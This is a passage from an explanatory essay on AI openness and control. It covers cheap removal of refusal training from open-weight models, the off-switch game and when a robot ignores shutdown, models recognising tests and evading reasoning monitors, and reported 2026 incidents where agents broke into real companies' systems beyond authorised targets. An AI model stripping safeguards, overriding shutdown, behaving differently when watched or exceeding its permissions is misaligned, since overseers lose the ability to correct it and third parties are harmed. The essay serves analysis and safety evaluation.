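Officials in Washington were debating restrictions at the time, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a powerful open-weight model. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and three days later Dario Amodei published a reply, which Willison summarises. Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. In practice, the two sides disagree about how capable a model can be before publishing it becomes reckless.

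### What publishing does to controllability

The signatories concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. The developer can no longer recall the model and loses most of its safeguards.

A closed model usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate software on its servers to screen what users ask and what the model answers. If the developer releases the weights, the screening software doesn't come with them, and anyone who downloads the model can undo the refusal training with a little more training on examples of obeying harmful requests.

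Removing the safety training from an open-weight model is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did it to Meta's Llama 2-Chat models by retraining them with one graphics chip and less than $200. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that retraining wasn't necessary. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When they blocked it, the models mostly stopped refusing.

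Developers can make a model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left out text relevant to biological weapons, and their models resisted a lot of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The method would be harder to apply to hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

| | Published weights | Access through the developer's servers |
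| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Nobody can recall every copy | The developer can switch it off |
| Removing safeguards | Anyone with a copy can do it | Users can only try to trick the model |
| Noticing misuse | Usually only the person running the copy can see it | The developer can monitor use and suspend accounts |
| Outside research | Anyone can examine and alter the model's internal workings | Researchers see what the developer lets them see |
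| Cutting off a legitimate user | The developer can't do it | The developer can do it at any time |

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says the company could analyse the attack only with an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, because the guardrails on closed models blocked the work (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Hugging Face earns its money from open models, so Delangue has a reason to tell the story this way. Still, an open model did help the company respond to a break-in by a closed developer's agents.

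### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the most capable models were at most a few months ahead of what the public could get. The research group Epoch AI had measured the gap in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

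That measurement is more than a year old. It also compares only released models, so open-weight models are further behind the models that developers keep for internal use. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers train them to do well on popular tests. American limits on Chinese developers' access to chips could widen the gap.

The lag matters because it is roughly how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability away from the public. Suppose a closed model learns in January to break into hospital networks, and an open-weight model matches it in April. Hospitals would then have three months to fix their systems.

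Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions gain too little time to be the main defence. But open-weight models soon match the leading closed models partly because developers are free to publish them, so the present lag doesn't show how long it would be if governments restricted publication. An American law alone might not lengthen it much, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### Spreading access

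In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he prefers a future where people hold power "in a decentralized way" to one where a handful of companies control superintelligence. He said OpenAI's goal is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), went further in *Built for broad benefit*, saying OpenAI wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

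Under this approach, OpenAI can still correct or withdraw its models, but users have access only as long as the company allows it. Altman says companies like his should not make the key decisions about AI alone, and he calls for "democratic processes". He doesn't say what those processes would be or what would happen if OpenAI disagreed with the outcome. He also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

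Altman and Pachocki would even accept some central control. They want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. An advocate of open weights could fairly object that such a body would be another single point of failure.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

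Their reasoning depends on separating three stages. Jotwell, a law review site, illustrates them with legal research: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because firms have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. The delay gives institutions time to find faults and write rules.

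Organisations can also limit what an AI system is able to do. *AI as Normal Technology* covers auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, a bank could let an agent prepare payments but allow only its staff to send them.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argued that AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers, which could justify keeping some products off the market.

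In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The alternative is non-proliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear non-proliferation required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They expect that a government trying to contain AI would need more and more control over what people can publish and research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still make those controls fail.

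Advocates of spreading control widely may be too quick to dismiss the limited supply of advanced chips. It still restricts who can train a frontier model, though it does much less to restrict who can run a model that is already public.

### How the theory has fared in 2026

In May, Google said a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. They added that Google had not defined what counted as human help, checked whether the agents had copied existing code, or released the code for others to examine. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

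In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. AI systems then solved several famous open problems in mathematics in the autumn. Those results don't directly refute the theory, because a mathematical proof is an invention, in their terms, and a computer can check it. Computers can rarely check the results of open-ended research.

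*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers in 2025 not to change their view of where AI is heading just because one product, GPT-5, disappointed them. By the same standard, one impressive result shouldn't overturn the normal-technology theory, but a long run of them should count against its prediction.

The theory is least convincing when applied to AI companies. A law firm may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that built it can start using it at once to develop the next one. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give courts and hospitals time to adjust without slowing the development of the most advanced models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, argues that technical progress on alignment is therefore urgent.

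Defenders can answer that a model on a company's server has limited effect until somebody uses it. A speaker on *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, made this point, saying that armies, governments and businesses all face significant friction in deploying AI. That friction is a good reason to doubt that a short technical lead would bring lasting dominance. It is less reassuring about agents that escape a test environment, because they can have an effect without anyone adopting them.

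### Whether defence can keep up with attack

The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Automatic tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders benefited most from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

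Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the transition to AI will be painless. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies could be similarly vulnerable now, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help these institutions use AI to find flaws in their systems, and to pay outsiders who report flaws.

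However, defenders must also be able to fix the flaws they find. A hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software, and an attacker needs only one such machine. If the hospital can't afford a new scanner, knowing about the weakness won't help it much.

Biological attacks are harder to carry out than cyberattacks because they require materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make them harder still by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Altman says society also needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. But nothing can undo a pandemic the way a backup can restore a company's files after a cyberattack. The case for publishing a model is therefore stronger for one that is good at finding software flaws than for one that could help design a virus, though a very capable general-purpose model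 might do both.

Resilience also requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to act, often with public money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. If open-weight models are only months behind, hospitals may face attackers with powerful AI well before Congress pays for their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access could help in the short run, and that early testing could give defenders time to prepare. A developer could combine the approaches by giving defenders its model first and publishing the weights several months later.

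Many models may also check one another less well than supporters hope. The July letter defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation spreads capability cheaply, but the new model may pick up the original's blind spots. If so, ten distilled models from ten companies would offer less protection than ten developed independently.

### Whether access gives people power

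Even if everyone had the same model, they wouldn't have the same power. Someone with a personal AGI might run one copy to help with a small business, while a company with a large data centre could run a million copies to compete with that business. The company could also train a better model, and the business owner would get it only when the company decided to sell or publish it.

Open weights don't remove this inequality, and they may shift power towards hardware suppliers. In September Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main place where people find open models, for almost $13 billion. The site hosts 3 million models and has 18 million developers, according to figures from Huang that Parekh cites.

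Supporters can reply that owning the site doesn't mean owning the models. If Nvidia treated users badly, developers could publish elsewhere, and people who had already downloaded a model would keep it. A business that can run the same model on several cloud firms' servers can also bargain over the price, which it can't do if one company controls both the model and the servers.

They also want to spread compute. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to it and to invest in shared data and testing tools. Altman would build enormous amounts of infrastructure to bring the price down. Cheaper compute would let more people run strong models, but it would also let the largest companies run more copies and train bigger models. To narrow the gap between those companies and smaller users, governments would probably have to reserve some compute for the smaller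 users or limit how much one company could own.

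## Can people control a system more capable than they are?

An order to halt a model is useless if the model can get around it, whether the order comes from an inspector, a president or the owner of a private copy. Supporters of a ban say nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Some computer scientists have argued that nobody ever will, because guaranteeing control would require solving a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

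### A checker for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that checked the prediction about itself and then did the opposite.

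The argument then connects halting to harm:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and always gives the right answer about whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, T. Write a new program that runs T sealed off from the world and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
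4. So the checker's verdict on the new program also reveals whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Under these assumptions, no procedure could correctly predict in every situation whether the superintelligence would do harm.

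The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that no checker can be right about every program without ever answering "don't know". An engineer could still refuse to run any program that hasn't been proved safe, which would block many harmless programs along with every harmful one. The paper's definition of containment excludes this approach because it requires the controller to let every harmless program run.

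The proof applies equally to programs much simpler than today's AI, so it can't show that a more capable system is harder to control than a less capable one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use their phones every day without any guarantee of safety. They doubt that a superintelligence would be similarly safe in practice, but the theorem doesn't settle that question.

A problem that can't be solved in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Among very simple programs of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before it halts. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, mathematicians had yet to settle about 40 programs of size five. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases of that size with a proof that a computer checked.

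Engineers can also choose to build a system that they can prove things about. Suppose a water heater runs software that nobody can predict, but a fuse cuts the power at 90 degrees. The water won't boil whatever the software does, and an engineer can prove this by examining only the fuse and the wiring. Formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program has a stated property, works on whole programs when their designers keep them simple enough. Engineers have used it in train scheduling.

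Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods suit only very restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This is a serious practical objection, because nobody can define "harm to people" as precisely as a temperature, and a system that talks to people can do harm by persuading them. But it is a judgment about engineering, and if it is right, people may have to give up some of the benefits of a superintelligence to get a system they can verify.

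### The off-switch game

A shutdown mechanism doesn't protect people if the system can disable it, and a capable system might have a reason to. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine will fail at almost any goal if someone switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what the human values. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

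Suppose there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which it is, but the robot doesn't. Let *e* be the human's error rate, the chance of stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good (80%) | Result if the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
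| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do good or harm. Waiting helps because the robot learns from the human's decision which of the two to expect.

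Human error reduces the value of that information. If the human is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8. If the human is wrong one time in three, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the human. Two-thirds of the loss comes from the human stopping good actions.

The flat error rate is a simplification, because in the paper the human errs less when more is at stake. For instance, a human who stopped the good action 12% of the time might allow the bad one only 2% of the time, which would make waiting worth about 7. Assuming fewer errors at higher stakes is reasonable when the stakes are easy to see. With a superintelligence, the most consequential proposals might also be the hardest to understand, and people could then make the most errors on them.

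The robot's knowledge matters as much as the human's. Suppose a more capable robot can tell that the action has a 99% chance of being good. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot does better to ignore any human who errs more than about 2% of the time, even if that human is as reliable as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Compared with a superintelligence, most adults might be as poor at judging when to use the switch as the toddler is.

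Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but it would then miss good opportunities, and the loss would grow with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the robot can learn what the human values only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

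Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon modelled humans as having limited powers of reasoning. They confirmed that a machine that maximises the human's utility will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what that utility is.

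### If the machine's model is wrong

Uncertainty about human values may be necessary, but it isn't enough. In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is well founded: it has the right list of things the human might want and sensible odds for each. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper revised in 2018, shows what can happen when a programmer gets the list wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching the person act.)

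In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human values. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human values, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

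That combination, a faulty robot and a human for whom the action is disastrous, occurs 5% of the time. The human loses 50 each time, or 2.5 averaged over all cases. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human can expect a net loss from using such robots. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because an order to shut down can't change the faulty robot's calculation.

Carey then tries some repairs:

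- **A built-in rule to obey shutdown orders.** This works as long as the robot can't avoid the order. The human gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. If the faulty robot can take a route on which no order can reach it, the losses return.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Working robots now shut down too, so nobody gets anything useful from them.
- **A reward that exactly makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

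Defenders of the off-switch approach can answer that the robot should also allow for mistakes in its own code. Carey responds that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. Designers would have to use shortcuts, which could also contain errors. People also need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong, so it should work even then.

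Carey preferred a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and that engineers can verify separately, like the fuse in the heater. The computability argument does not prevent this. It is harder to ensure that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove the module and has some incentive to keep it. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system but did not produce one.

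*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks a human. The agent's learned rewards give it a reason to ask, so its designers don't need to build in uncertainty about human values. This is closer to how developers train models now, but a mistake in the rewards could still remove that reason.

Other recent work has found more ways for correction to fail. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine watching a person may be unable to tell which of two goals the person has, even if the person acts perfectly. Someone filling a kettle might want tea or coffee, and a machine that thought the two equally likely would still think so after watching. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that modify themselves. Such an agent might discard a concept like consent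 because it didn't help with the agent's task, and would then treat a correction about consent as noise. The paper doesn't claim to have shown this in any system now in use.

### How laypeople direct experts

Many people doubt that a gap in ability makes control impossible, because people routinely direct others who know more than they do. Patients decide whether to have heart surgery they couldn't perform themselves, and presidents with no military experience command generals.

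Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company, has to get an agent, such as an employee, to act in its interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent should be easier to direct in one way, because it has no built-in interests that conflict with its principal's. Conflict still arises because nobody can specify in advance how the agent should act in every situation, just as no employment contract covers everything.

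Patients can control surgeons without understanding surgery because they rely on second opinions, licensing boards, courts and the surgeon's own conscience. Much of that support is missing or weaker for AI.

**Shared motives.** People can leave many instructions unsaid because they share motives. Nobody has to tell a surgeon not to take a spare kidney during another operation. A model's motives come from its training and could be very unlike a person's. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, AI doesn't need to share people's motives in general, but developers would still have to make it reliable in situations where it could really seize power, which they can't safely rehearse. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a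 hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

A surgeon who operates drunk can lose a licence or go to prison. A court can fine an AI model's developer but has no obvious way to deter the model itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI that resists correction to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired. Employers can usually cope with one such person, partly because the employee has no great advantage over the company's lawyers.

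**Speed.** *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) observes that once people automate a task, computers usually end up doing it far faster and at far greater scale than humans. A patient can take days to think about an operation, but if a system made thousands of decisions an hour, people could at most review a sample or approve them in batches.

A second copy of an AI model is a much weaker check on the first than a second surgeon is on a colleague. The copies have the same blind spots, while the second surgeon has different training and a different reputation to protect. Copies that wanted to act together would also have the same aims from the start, whereas generals planning a coup have to recruit other officers, any of whom might report them.

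Being able to copy a model also gives people an advantage they lack with human experts. A developer can put the same model through a thousand variations of a situation, changing one detail each time. The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model if a new one behaves badly.

The comparison shows that people can direct someone who knows much more than they do about one subject. A superintelligence would also be better than everyone else at law, politics and persuasion, which surgeons usually aren't. Even among humans, this control sometimes fails, as when an army overthrows its government.

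### Whether alignment is enough

Most of these problems would be less frightening if the system's goals matched people's. But OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They used the point to argue for shared limits on capability.

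The off-switch game gives one reason to think they are right. The robot that ignores a human who errs 2% of the time is trying to do what is best for that human, and by its own calculation it succeeds. If alignment means serving people's interests, a well-aligned system could have a good reason to override their decisions.

Developers could instead count obedience as part of alignment, so that a perfectly aligned system always stopped when told. People could then stop the system but might not know when they should. Suppose such a system manages a country's electricity grid and proposes a redesign that no engineer can understand. The system will comply if the minister refuses. But its last 200 proposals all worked and she has no grounds for refusing this one, so she approves it. The system is in effect making the decision, even though she still has the authority to refuse.

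One reply is that an aligned system could explain itself. It would try to help the minister understand, and it might be a better teacher than any human adviser. She needs to know what the redesign will do, what could go wrong and whether engineers could reverse it, but she doesn't need to follow the engineering, just as a patient doesn't need to follow the surgery. An aligned system would tell her these things honestly and point out which choices depended on her values.

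This would probably work for many decisions, especially reversible ones whose results people can see for themselves. It is less convincing when there is no short explanation. A chess engine can display the millions of positions behind a move, and a grandmaster may still not see why the move is best. Any summary the minister could read in an afternoon would leave out nearly everything, and the system would choose what to include.

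The reply also works only if the system is aligned, which the minister can't take for granted. A misaligned system could mislead her with an equally clear and reassuring explanation. To rely on what it told her, she would need a way to check it without trusting the system.

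## What evidence would show that a model is under control

Suppose a minister's officials want to check a developer's claim that its agent won't break into computers without permission. Evidence for that claim builds up in seven steps, from saying what would count as a failure to deciding whether to use the model.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
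| Define the failure | A worry, such as agents breaking into computers | A description precise enough to count by | It omits failures nobody imagined |
| Test | The model and a set of staged tasks | A failure rate | The model may act differently in real use |
| Watch real use | Logs of the model's actions and reasoning | Alerts | The monitor may miss things or accept a false explanation |
| Record incidents | Alerts, complaints and searches of old logs | A list of incidents and their causes | The developer may not look in the right place, or may blame the wrong cause |
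| Write the safety case | Everything so far | An argument that the risk is acceptable | Several parts of the argument may fail together |
| Have outsiders review it | The safety case and whatever else the developer shows them | A second opinion | Reviewers can't judge what they don't see |
| Decide | The case and the review | Release, restriction or a pause | The developer may set the pass mark after seeing the results |

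### Deciding what counts as a failure

Permission is harder to define than it looks. In one of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, it attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. A rule against entering any system without permission would cover this case, but a rule against *knowingly* exceeding permission might not.

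Developers also set their own thresholds. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research, and in August it rated the risk from such automation as low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report. A developer may have good reason to revise a threshold as people learn more, but if it does so while its models are approaching that threshold, it is partly choosing the standard by which its own models are judged.

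### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run the agent 3,000 times and it never breaks in anywhere. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

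If customers run the agent a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 break-ins a day. Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to rule out more than one a day, and about 1.1 billion to rule out more than one a year.

Anthropic's records show how easily a sample can miss rare failures. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A reviewer who read 3,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

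The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and repeat each many times. If 3,000 runs come from 30 scenarios, and a given scenario causes a failure either every time or never, the testers have only 30 independent observations. They can say only that fewer than about 10% of such scenarios would cause a failure.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the developer tried repeatedly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer that keeps retraining the model until a version passes has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 versions, even if none of them is any safer.

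After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while its replacement, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. That is a large improvement, but if OpenAI ran the test 100 times, the true rate could still be almost 3%. A model that has stopped making one kind of mistake may also still make others. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

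Models also outgrow tests of what they *can* do. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not work out an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. By August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. Once models score close to the maximum, a test can't measure how much more they could do. That is a serious gap for a developer whose main argument is that its model isn't capable enough to do much damage.

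### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Much of the evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Sometimes a model writes there about how testers will score or reward its work, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". Testers can count those cases but will miss any in which the model recognises a test without writing that down.

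Even a large number of clean test runs may be weak evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, but it recognizes 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use then rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 10,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. If the model recognizes every test, the 3,000 runs provide no bound. The testers don't know how many tests the model recognized, so they don't know which of these cases applies.

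A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. Testers can check by adding or removing clues that reveal the test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, but this works only for clues they have noticed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that test recognition might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

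### The break-ins of 2026

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's four incidents all happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside firm. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. The company gave Congress a similar explanation in a letter it later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes the letter. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

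By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the models from particular points in the transcripts with different evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model had called off its attack after realising that its target was real, but when the researchers reran it, it usually carried on.

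Anthropic identified two faults, "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and "recklessness" (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It judged the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. The models had stuck to the tasks they were given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had coordinated, pursued other goals or tried to hide what they had done.

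Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models on tests of this kind. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise was a simulation, and the newer models' output identified it as one before they did anything harmful.

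Isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but not a fifth, in which testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported.

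### Finding incidents in the records

A short list of incidents is reassuring only if someone has searched thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until it was gathering material for METR in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them. The company had little choice but to use Claude to review those, because one person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 700 years of full-time work. The review found no other cases as severe as the four, but it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

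That worry has some support. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block an action while a model is working reliably caught the incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The blog post on the August report describes an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. After finding the gap, Anthropic lowered its past assessment of safety in that area. A log may have no alerts because nothing happened or because nobody was checking, so a developer needs to test its monitors regularly on known examples of bad conduct.

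A count of incidents gives little information about how bad each one was. METR plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. On those scales, an agent that deletes the wrong file and reports the mistake would rank well below one that breaks out of its test environment and hides the evidence.

### Anthropic's safety case

Developers use this evidence to argue that a system is safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt at such an argument, found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report puts the risk from misalignment one step higher, at "low".

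Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims:

- Models probably don't have strong abilities that they are hiding.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but that nobody has found is very unlikely.
- Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would cause little harm.
- If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
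- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is undiscovered and present everywhere.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
- The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Setting out the claims separately lets a critic attack one of them without disputing the whole conclusion. It also shows where the argument is weakest. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment and a 60% chance that safeguards would stop the resulting catastrophe. The remaining risk is 3% × 40%, or 1.2%.

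That multiplication works only if the safeguards are just as reliable against a model that has already fooled its testers, and they may not be. A model that can hide its aims during an alignment assessment may also be good at getting past monitors. If it could always do both, the risk would be the full 3%. These percentages are only illustrative, but the problem affects any safety case that relies on several layers of defence. Anthropic acknowledges related limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

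### METR's review

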